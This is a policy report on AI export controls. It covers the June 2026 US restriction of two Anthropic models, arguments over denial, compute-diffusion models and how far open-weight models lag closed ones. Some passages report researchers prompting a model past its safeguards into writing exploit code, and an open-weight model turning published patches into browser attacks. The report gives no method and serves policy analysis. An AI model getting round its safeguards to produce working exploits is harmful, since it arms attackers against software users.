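# When Cheap, Widely Available AI Defeats Export Controls on Chips and Models

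## Denial policies and the argument that cheap AI defeats them

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending sensitive products, software or technical knowledge abroad or providing them to a foreign national. Since 2022 the United States, joined in part by the Netherlands and Japan, has used them to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence, at first by restricting advanced chips and the machines that make them. In June 2026 the United States also restricted two finished AI models. This report uses "denial" to mean policies that keep AI chips, model weights or access to models from chosen countries or groups. Critics argue that denial cannot work for long, because developers beyond American reach publish models nearly as good as the best ones, and anyone can download them and run them cheaply.

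### What a government can withhold, and from whom

Developers train a language model by passing enormous amounts of text through it and gradually adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its output. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with that file and suitable machines can run the model. Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the amount of calculation available, which depends on the number and quality of the chips. Training needs a great deal of compute for a single project, while inference needs only a little for each answer but a great deal for billions of answers.

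The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests to machines that the developer or a licensed partner runs. This lets the developer turn a customer away, filter requests or switch the model off. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Users can train away the refusals that the developer built in, and nobody can recall the copies. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date.

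Governments can try to withhold chips, rented computing power, model weights and access to hosted models. Chips are the most tangible of these, and few firms make them. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, which draws on Stanford's AI Index, three American companies (Nvidia, Google and Amazon) accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. Firms in the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment. A government can also restrict the renting of chips in distant data centres, which gives foreign customers compute without moving any hardware. The weights of closed models need protection from theft as well as from export. Customers reach hosted models with an account and a password. To evade these controls, smugglers move chips, spies or disgruntled staff copy weights, and customers use false identities to get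 into hosted services.

Denial policies target two different groups. The first is a rival state, in practice mostly China, that has its own engineers, its own chip industry and the money to train models. The second is criminals, terrorists and small hostile states, which mostly have to use what others have built. American policy towards China has been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how, in January 2026, the US reopened a route for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China while Congress was discussing tighter limits on cloud access.

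### The model controls of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had heavy safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was suspending both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

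Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

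Anthropic ran the Amazon tests on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The report also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the other models matched what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do, not everything the underlying model can do. In a letter of June 18, four members of Congress had asked Lutnick whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same or a similar capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

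A rule of January 2025 had already extended export controls to model weights, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commentators nonetheless often call the June letter the first time the United States controlled an AI model rather than the chips it runs on. The letter was new in treating the model itself as controlled technology and remote use of it as an export. The Bureau had taken the opposite view of remote access in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill then before Congress would have granted it the power that the letter assumed.

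While Anthropic's models were off, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Paying subscribers to its coding service got the model on June 13, and the weights followed on June 16 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives both dates, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* (2026) also gives June 16 for the weights. GLM-5.2 was then the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index, and Z.ai advertised it in the model card *GLM-5.2-FP8* as having "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

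The United States lifted its order in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the controls altogether, and on July 1 Anthropic restored access. Kessler told the House committee that other developers now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they bypassed the voluntary review the President had set up in early June.

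### The case for denial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the fullest argument for keeping AI from dangerous groups, predates these events. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and the harm can grow to a catastrophe. They would restrict the use of AI to engineer pathogens and to attack power and water systems. An engineered pathogen copies itself while doctors are still looking for a cure. Power and water systems run on software that operators may leave unpatched for years, and an attacker needs only one flaw. The threat of retaliation may deter states, but terrorists are less predictable, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that governments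 have to limit what terrorists are able to do.

The proposal follows the approach used for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where governments control the scarce inputs. It treats compute as the equivalent input for AI, reporting a correlation above 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard tests. Chips, unlike ideas or data, are also physical objects that inspectors can count. Under the proposal, states would control advanced chips as they do enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient, owners would report every resale or move, and officers would visit data centres to compare the chips on site with the declared stock. The chips could help with enforcement, since a chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks, and shut itself down in the wrong country.

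However, the correlation concerns what it takes to make a good model, and a group that downloads one has skipped that step. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and add two more defences, which are protecting weights from theft and putting safeguards on hosted models, such as filters and customer identity checks. They also propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They think publication may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because it is irreversible and puts the ability within anyone's reach. The scheme therefore depends on restraint by every capable developer, including those in China. They argue that China and the United States have the same reason to want this restraint, much as both had reason to want Russia's uranium accounted for after the Soviet collapse.

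They do not ask the United States to keep its models secret from China. Security that could withstand a superpower's spies would take years of effort, they write, and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Against a rival state, they rely mainly on the threat of sabotage. Others, such as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argue for using export controls on China itself. FDD (2025) maintains that controls on chips, networking, memory and know-how "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and field frontier models, and that they are worth having even if imperfect. The United States would use the time gained to expand allied supply, tighten enforcement and put American AI to use sooner.

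### The case that denial fails

Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former budget chief for the US intelligence community, published the opposing case, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), on the day Fable 5 came back. They grant that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed, but deny that export controls can prevent this. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening chip restrictions, and that the restrictions may have helped narrow it by forcing Chinese firms to build a cheaper, self-sufficient set of technologies and give it away. Graylin had earlier written in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three.

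They also cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures reflect what price-conscious developers choose, and only indirectly what the models can do.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the ban does harm at home and abroad. Every foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight learned that depending on American AI is a risk, and the most available alternatives are Chinese. A ban on foreign nationals also shuts out many of the engineers who build the models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. They write that a deployed commercial model "is not enriched uranium". Hendrycks and colleagues had made that comparison about chips,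 which inspectors can count, so the two sides are partly discussing different things.

Their account of June needs correcting where it dates GLM-5.2 to the day after the order and calls it the market's reply. Only subscribers had access that day, and Z.ai released the weights four days after the order. No one trains a model of some 750 billion parameters in that time. Z.ai may have chosen its timing and slogan in response to Washington, but it had a model ready to release in any case, which if anything supports their larger point.

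Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes a more moderate version of the argument. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers have built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen family. The essay concedes that downloads are not the same as products or revenue. It concludes that controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, which was the larger ambition of denial, but that they still impose costs and delays in chipmaking equipment, protect some uniquely sensitive military technology and can "buy time".

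### Four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Put together from their essays, it runs as follows:

1. Ability close to the frontier soon exists outside the controls.
2. The people whom the controls target can afford to run it, or to train it themselves.
3. Chips and the newest models give no large advantage that wide access leaves untouched.
4. The delay that controls still buy is not worth its cost.

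The conclusion that denial is futile depends on all four premises. A reader who accepts the first two but doubts the third has a reason to keep restricting chips, and a reader who doubts only the fourth may support controls while expecting them to fail eventually.

To judge whether an ability will soon exist outside the controls, we need to measure the lag between a closed model first reaching a given level and an open-weight model reaching it. We have to measure this for the abilities that worry governments, since we may learn little about pathogens from a short lag in web programming. We also have to allow for a change of policy in China that could sharply reduce the supply of strong open-weight models, a prospect that Park (2026) raises in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether restricting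 access to one provider's models controls the capability or only determines who can get it easily. Even if it only makes the capability harder to get, that may help against a weak and impatient attacker.

Whether AI is affordable depends on who is paying for it. The weights of GLM-5.2 fill 1.51 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon* notes that running them takes a cluster of business-grade chips or a workstation with very large memory. Renting is far cheaper, at about $1.40 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $4.40 per million of output, but the operator of a rented service can see requests and refuse them. Judging affordability therefore requires comparing the full cost of a finished task, on both rented and private machines, and the cost of training a model to a given level with the budget of a ministry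 or a criminal gang.

The claim about remaining advantages is harder to test, and figures on downloads or market share do not help. Two countries may have the same model while one of them has the chips to run a hundred times as many copies and to train the successor. Testing the claim would require knowing how much additional compute helps in research, in military use and in attacks on computer networks, and how much a small difference in model quality affects a contest between two sides. Graylin expects competitors to replicate whatever the leader builds and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but four years would be a very long time in AI.

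Judging the last premise means weighing the length of the delay, and what defenders or the leading state do with it, against lost sales, lost trust and the rival's incentive to build its own supply. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* treats the consequences of controlling too much as being as dire as those of controlling too little. The weighing also requires guessing what would have happened without controls. A narrowing gap between American and Chinese models is equally consistent with restrictions that spurred China on and restrictions that kept it from drawing level.

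## Denying a set capability and denying the lead

As costs fall, a small developer can afford to train what only the richest could train a few years earlier, and the richest can train something better for the same money. A government that wants to keep one particular ability from terrorists, such as help with engineering a pathogen, has failed once they can afford it. It may still succeed in keeping a rival state behind, because the leader also gains from falling costs.

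### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out a simple model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer spends i dollars on compute for training. The price of chips determines how many operations the money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance those operations produce, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both the conversion of dollars into operations and the conversion of operations into performance improve over time. Pilz and colleagues call the combined conversion compute efficiency.

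When compute efficiency rises, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. This is the access effect. A developer that keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, left and up, in the curve of performance against investment. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had already described them for algorithms that learn from less data.

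Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big companies that build AI tools into their products, invest a good deal without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. A model gains a new ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a set level. The large investors reach that level first, then the secondary actors, and eventually individuals. By the time an individual can train a model with Capability X, the large investors have moved well beyond it and may have discovered other dangerous abilities that nobody else has yet.

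The model makes some strong assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues relax later in the paper. It holds every actor's spending constant, but the largest developers have raised theirs much faster than anyone else, which widens their lead. It gives everyone the same efficiency gains, but leading companies keep many advances secret and some design their own chips, which also favours the leader and slows the spread of capabilities to others. The most important assumption for denial is that actors can use only models they have trained themselves, which leaves out published weights.

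### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability costs $1 billion to train at first and that the cost falls by a factor of three each year. A leader spends $1 billion on each model, a mid-sized developer $100 million and a small group $1 million. After t years the capability costs $1 billion ÷ 3^t, so a developer with a budget of B can afford it after log₃($1 billion ÷ B) years. The leader can afford it at once, the mid-sized developer after 2.1 years, when the cost has fallen tenfold, and the small group after 6.3 years, when it has fallen a thousandfold.

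The table compares everyone's models at those dates and at one in between. It gives each model's effective compute, which accounts for both cheaper chips and better algorithms, as a multiple of the effective compute used to train the first $1 billion model. The last column is for a leader that triples its spending every year.

| Years passed | Cost of the original capability | Small group ($1 million) | Mid-sized developer ($100 million) | Leader ($1 billion) | Leader that triples its spending yearly |
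|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | $100 million | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 4.2 | $10 million | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6.3 | $1 million | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In just over six years, the price of the capability falls from a giant company's budget to a small firm's. Yet the leader with a constant budget has ten times the effective compute of the mid-sized developer at every date. The mid-sized developer stays 2.1 years behind the leader, and the small group 6.3 years. If the leader triples its spending each year, the gap grows. That leader would be spending $1 trillion on a single model by the last date in the table, so it could hardly keep this up much longer.

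If export controls make compute four times as expensive for the mid-sized developer, it reaches the capability after 3.4 years instead of 2.1, a delay of about 15 months. Any later capability is delayed by the same 15 months, however long the controls last. The controls therefore only postpone a given capability, but while they last, they also keep the developer further behind the leader, with a fortieth of the leader's effective compute instead of a tenth.

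Publishing weights helps the small group far more than cheaper training does. If the mid-sized developer publishes its model after 2.1 years, the small group has the capability that day, more than four years before it could have paid for the training, and has to pay only for inference. The leader still has a model with ten times the effective compute.

### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target that correspond to these two results. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability that a government wants to keep from certain actors. Her examples are helping a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A frontier target concerns who has the most capable systems at a given time. Toner was replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's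 proposal to control chips the way governments control enriched uranium.

Toner asks the reader to imagine that nuclear technology kept improving, so that a tactical weapon needed ever less uranium and ever less enrichment. At first, inspectors could focus on large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. AI has developed in this way. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

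She considers chip export controls useless against someone who stacks eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build the clusters that train frontier models, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. She also supports limited delays in the spread of dangerous abilities to give society time to prepare, but objects to relying on denial indefinitely.

Some fixed capabilities may never have needed a large cluster. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar design tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. A government that watched only the largest training projects would miss such a tool from the start.

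The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models could have had either aim. If it was meant to deny a set level of hacking ability, it could work only until other developers reached that level. It could also have been meant to keep American agencies ahead of Chinese ones, in which case it could still succeed after China had an equally good model, provided the Americans had something better by then.

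### When the value of an ability depends on other people

Toner's distinction is clearest when an ability's value doesn't depend on what anyone else does. But a tool that exploits a software flaw works only until defenders install a fix. If defenders fixed every flaw a given model can find before attackers got the model, attackers would have little left to use it on. The government would then need to withhold the model only until the repairs were done, and later drops in its price would matter much less. Where operators leave software unpatched for years, as in many power and water systems, the tool keeps its value and the government faces the ordinary problem of denying a set capability.

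Attackers can also use security fixes to find flaws. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Attackers with a model like this do not need to find an unknown flaw if they can attack before users receive the update, so even a defender with the best model in the world remains exposed if it ships fixes slowly.

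Other abilities are valuable only to whoever is ahead. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, where a slight speed advantage lets a trader exploit tiny market inefficiencies, and law, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument. Followers in such a contest can improve every year and still lose. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use chess to show that the value of a stronger system depends on the opponent. Any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion, so a stronger engine helps only against other engines. By the same reasoning, a state that uses AI to count aircraft in satellite images needs a set level of skill, while a state whose AI has to outwit an enemy's AI needs to be ahead. Denial can keep working against the second state long after it has failed against the first.

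Some people argue that being ahead is enough even against terrorists, because defenders can use a frontier model to stop attacks by anyone with a weaker one. Toner accepts that this can partly work in some cases. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader whose model is hardly better than the attacker's can still run far more copies of it. But they point out that some fields favour the attacker. Even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

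Software security has provided a large test of this idea. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model for finding software flaws, so that they could repair important software before others had comparable models. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model two releases before.

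Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. The number of patches was low partly because most of the reports were recent and the usual period for repairs is 90 days. But by November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities across 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Its count probably misses some unannounced repairs. Even so, the better model has mostly sped up the search for flaws, while people still have to check the flaws, fix them and distribute the patches.

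Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states exactly what a head start for defenders requires. They must finish deploying their protection before capable attackers obtain a substitute for the model, and also before the developer releases it to the public. Commey treats each waiting time as random, with a constant chance of ending at any moment. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ and public release follows after τ years, the defenders succeed with probability

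μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline assumes that attackers take about 1.05 years on average. With release after one year, defenders who need six months on average succeed about 64 percent of the time, and those who need two years succeed about 26 percent of the time. Restricting a model can backfire if sophisticated attackers can steal it or switch to a foreign equivalent sooner than ordinary defenders can, because the restriction then delays the defenders more. Casual criminals usually lack those routes, so the restriction may still hold them back.

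### Diminishing returns

In the worked example the leader always has at least ten times the effective compute of the mid-sized developer, but this says nothing about how much better its model is. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage will fade, even for a leader that keeps outspending everyone else. They measure performance by loss, which is a model's error in predicting the next piece of a text. Loss falls with compute C according to

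L = A × C^(−α) + L₀,

where L₀ is error that no amount of compute can remove and α is about 0.155. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of the removable error. When little of that error is left, 30 percent of it is a very small improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts there and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. The gap in loss widens, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. An older estimate of α moves the peak to about ten years. They conclude that restricting compute may not be enough to keep frontier ability from becoming ubiquitous. They attribute the convergence to models learning to imitate human text, from which they can pick up only so many abilities. They are less sure about models that learn from synthetic data or through trial and error, and about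 contests in which each side looks for situations that the other handles badly.

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, have since shown that the result depends on the measure. If a measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap always closes in the long run. If it has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which barely grows. The gap can therefore close on one measure of a skill but not on another measure of the same skill.

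Suppose a model has a small chance of making a mistake at each step of a task. On short tasks, better models soon become hard to tell apart because success rates can't exceed 100 percent. But the length of task a model can finish with, say, even odds is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate. Halving the error rate doubles that length, however small the rate already was, but takes about 90 times as much training compute on the usual scaling estimates.

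These relationships give both results when applied to the leader and the mid-sized developer in the worked example. The error gap is in units of the removable error of the first $1 billion model.

| Years passed | Error gap, constant budgets | Leader's task length relative to the developer's, constant budgets | Error gap, leader triples its spending | Leader's task length relative to the developer's, leader triples its spending |
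|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 1.4 times | 0.43 | 1.4 times |
| 2.1 | 0.30 | 1.4 times | 0.51 | 2.0 times |
| 4.2 | 0.21 | 1.4 times | 0.46 | 2.9 times |
| 6.3 | 0.15 | 1.4 times | 0.37 | 4.2 times |

If budgets stay constant, the error gap shrinks by about two thirds while the leader's relative advantage in task length does not change. If the leader triples its spending, the error gap rises and then falls, as Gundlach and colleagues predict, but the advantage in task length triples. An analyst could use the same two models to argue either that the follower is catching up or that it is falling further behind.

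Fogelson and colleagues draw much the same line as Toner for chip controls, though by a different route. They argue that controls "function as a delay rather than a permanent ceiling" on an adversary when further gains in an ability stop mattering past some point, but can sustain a gap when more is always better. Many dangerous abilities seem to belong to the first group, since most of the harm may become possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps in making a weapon. But the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of the attack and the ability to adapt to an active defender may have no useful limit. A criminal group and a state could therefore have the same model and pose very different threats.

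The reply to Gundlach and colleagues shows that the leader's advantage can last on some measures, not that it will. Nobody has established which measures best describe military or scientific power. The reply also depends on the leader's spending continuing to grow faster than everyone else's. Fogelson and colleagues expect that growth to continue only while revenue rises quickly enough to justify the cost. If revenue falls short, the gap in compute may begin to close.

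## The gap between open-weight and closed models

The first premise of the case against denial is that ability close to the frontier soon exists outside the controls. Whether this holds depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Analysts' estimates of that lag range from about two months to ten, and they can differ widely even for a single model. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 two months earlier, so by Z.ai's reckoning the lag in coding was two months at most. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on many hard tests, and found GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then 3.4 months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which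 tests AI models for the US government, ran its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

All three comparisons can be honest. The people who made them chose different tests and had different ideas of what counts as catching up.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The threshold method measures the lag on one test at a time. The analyst picks a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and finds the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each one. The lag at that score is the time between the two releases. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, which passed several thresholds on several tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which passed the same thresholds, on January 20, 2025,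 a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

A stricter rule doubles this figure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) averaged each model's results on a set of tests typical of the period. R1 had caught up at certain scores on certain tests, but its average was still 12.1 points below o1-preview's. Open-weight models closed that gap only when DeepSeek updated R1 in late May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview was released.

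The starting date used to measure the lag matters as much. Suppose a closed model scores 100 on January 1, a better one scores 110 on May 1, and an open-weight model scores 100 on June 1. The open-weight model is five months behind if the lag is measured from when a closed model first scored 100, but only one month behind if it is measured from when a closed model first scored higher. The four-month difference is how long 100 remained the best closed-model score.

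The research institute Epoch AI uses the later starting date. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score so that models from different dates can be compared. For each day in a period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available, finds the most recent day on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counts the days since. In October 2025, it reported that the lag had averaged three months, or about seven index points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or eight points.

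Epoch's "not significantly better" standard favours the open-weight model, treating it as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of many random resamples of the test results. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag for early 2026 would be six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on best estimates Kimi was at least five months behind. But the plausible range was 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, which leaves a fair chance that Kimi was no worse.

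The lag also grows between open-weight releases. The AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, nobody had published better weights, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is lowest on release day, while Epoch's average includes the weeks between releases.

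Raschka's other release-day figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

### Looking back and looking forward

These figures all show how long ago closed models first reached the level that the best open-weight model has reached now. A government deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know how long it will be before anyone can download an equally capable one, and nobody can measure that when the decision has to be made.

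Open-weight models have since matched Claude Fable 5, which the United States restricted in June 2026, but the measured lag depends on the measure used. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 fell short of Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it, so an open-weight model had reached Fable 5's level by November 4 at the latest, 148 days after Fable 5's release. But Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on the average that Cloutier and colleagues use. If Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on July 27 as scheduled, the lag by that measure was only 48 days. Officials could not have known either number in June, and they would still have to decide which one to believe.

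Listing past lags by the closed model's release date gives a misleading basis for forecasts, because the recent entries are skewed towards short lags. If a closed model came out three months ago, any open-weight model that has caught up with it did so in less than three months, and the slower cases are missing because those models have not caught up yet. A chart of these lags will bend towards zero at its recent end whatever the true trend. Listing the lags by the open-weight model's release date avoids this problem, but the chart then covers only gaps that have already closed.

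Linear extrapolations have also predicted the gap poorly. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around December 3. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, although on a different Artificial Analysis index.

Cloutier and colleagues also see the lag shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three periods and find that open-weight models caught up with the first leading closed model of each period in about half the time it took in the period before. With only three periods, this result depends heavily on which model is chosen to start each one. They start the latest period with Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it the first reliable model for long tasks. Kimi K2.6 overtook it after 4.8 months. GPT-5.2 came out soon after Claude Opus 4.5 and did better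 on the researchers' own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. If the period started with GPT-5.2 instead, the lag would still be shorter than the previous period's 8.5 months, but not by half.

### Public tests and private tests

In a spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private tests, whose questions the testers mostly keep to themselves. On both sets, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets have no test in common, so the growth is unlikely to come from a quirk in one of them. The estimates are based on about 110 threshold crossings, meaning cases where a model reached a set score. They are rough because no test has scores for every model and somebody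 has to judge which crossings were really the first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and the researchers overruled some.

A developer that can see a test's questions can train its model on similar problems or fail to remove the questions from its training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed ones do, because a reputation for keeping up brings them investment and users. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps them raise those scores.

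The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the tests DeepSeek selected, the model was about equal to closed models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it about equal to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Unlike DeepSeek, CAISI had committed to a list of tests before it saw any results. The commitment is relevant because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and some readers may suspect it of wanting a large gap.

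CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 gives scores for each test. The table shows some of them, in percent, beside those of two American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| School mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
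| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Repairing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 is close to parity in school mathematics, though CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends and found scores 5 to 10 percent lower without it. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by six points on the software test with public problems and by 36 points on the one with unpublished problems. In CAISI's earlier round, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini scored 41 percent on PortBench, about the same as GLM-5.2.

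Secrecy may not explain all of that difference, because the two benchmarks also test different tasks. In PortBench, a model rebuilds a whole command-line program and is scored on how many hidden checks the new version passes, while in SWE-Bench Verified it repairs a reported fault. Open-weight models may be worse at the larger job. Either explanation is bad news for anyone who wants to use GLM-5.2 on a long and unfamiliar task.

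The gap also depends on the kind of work. In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at building websites in a blind vote by developers. The result helped inspire the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyberattack ability.

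### What distorts the measurements

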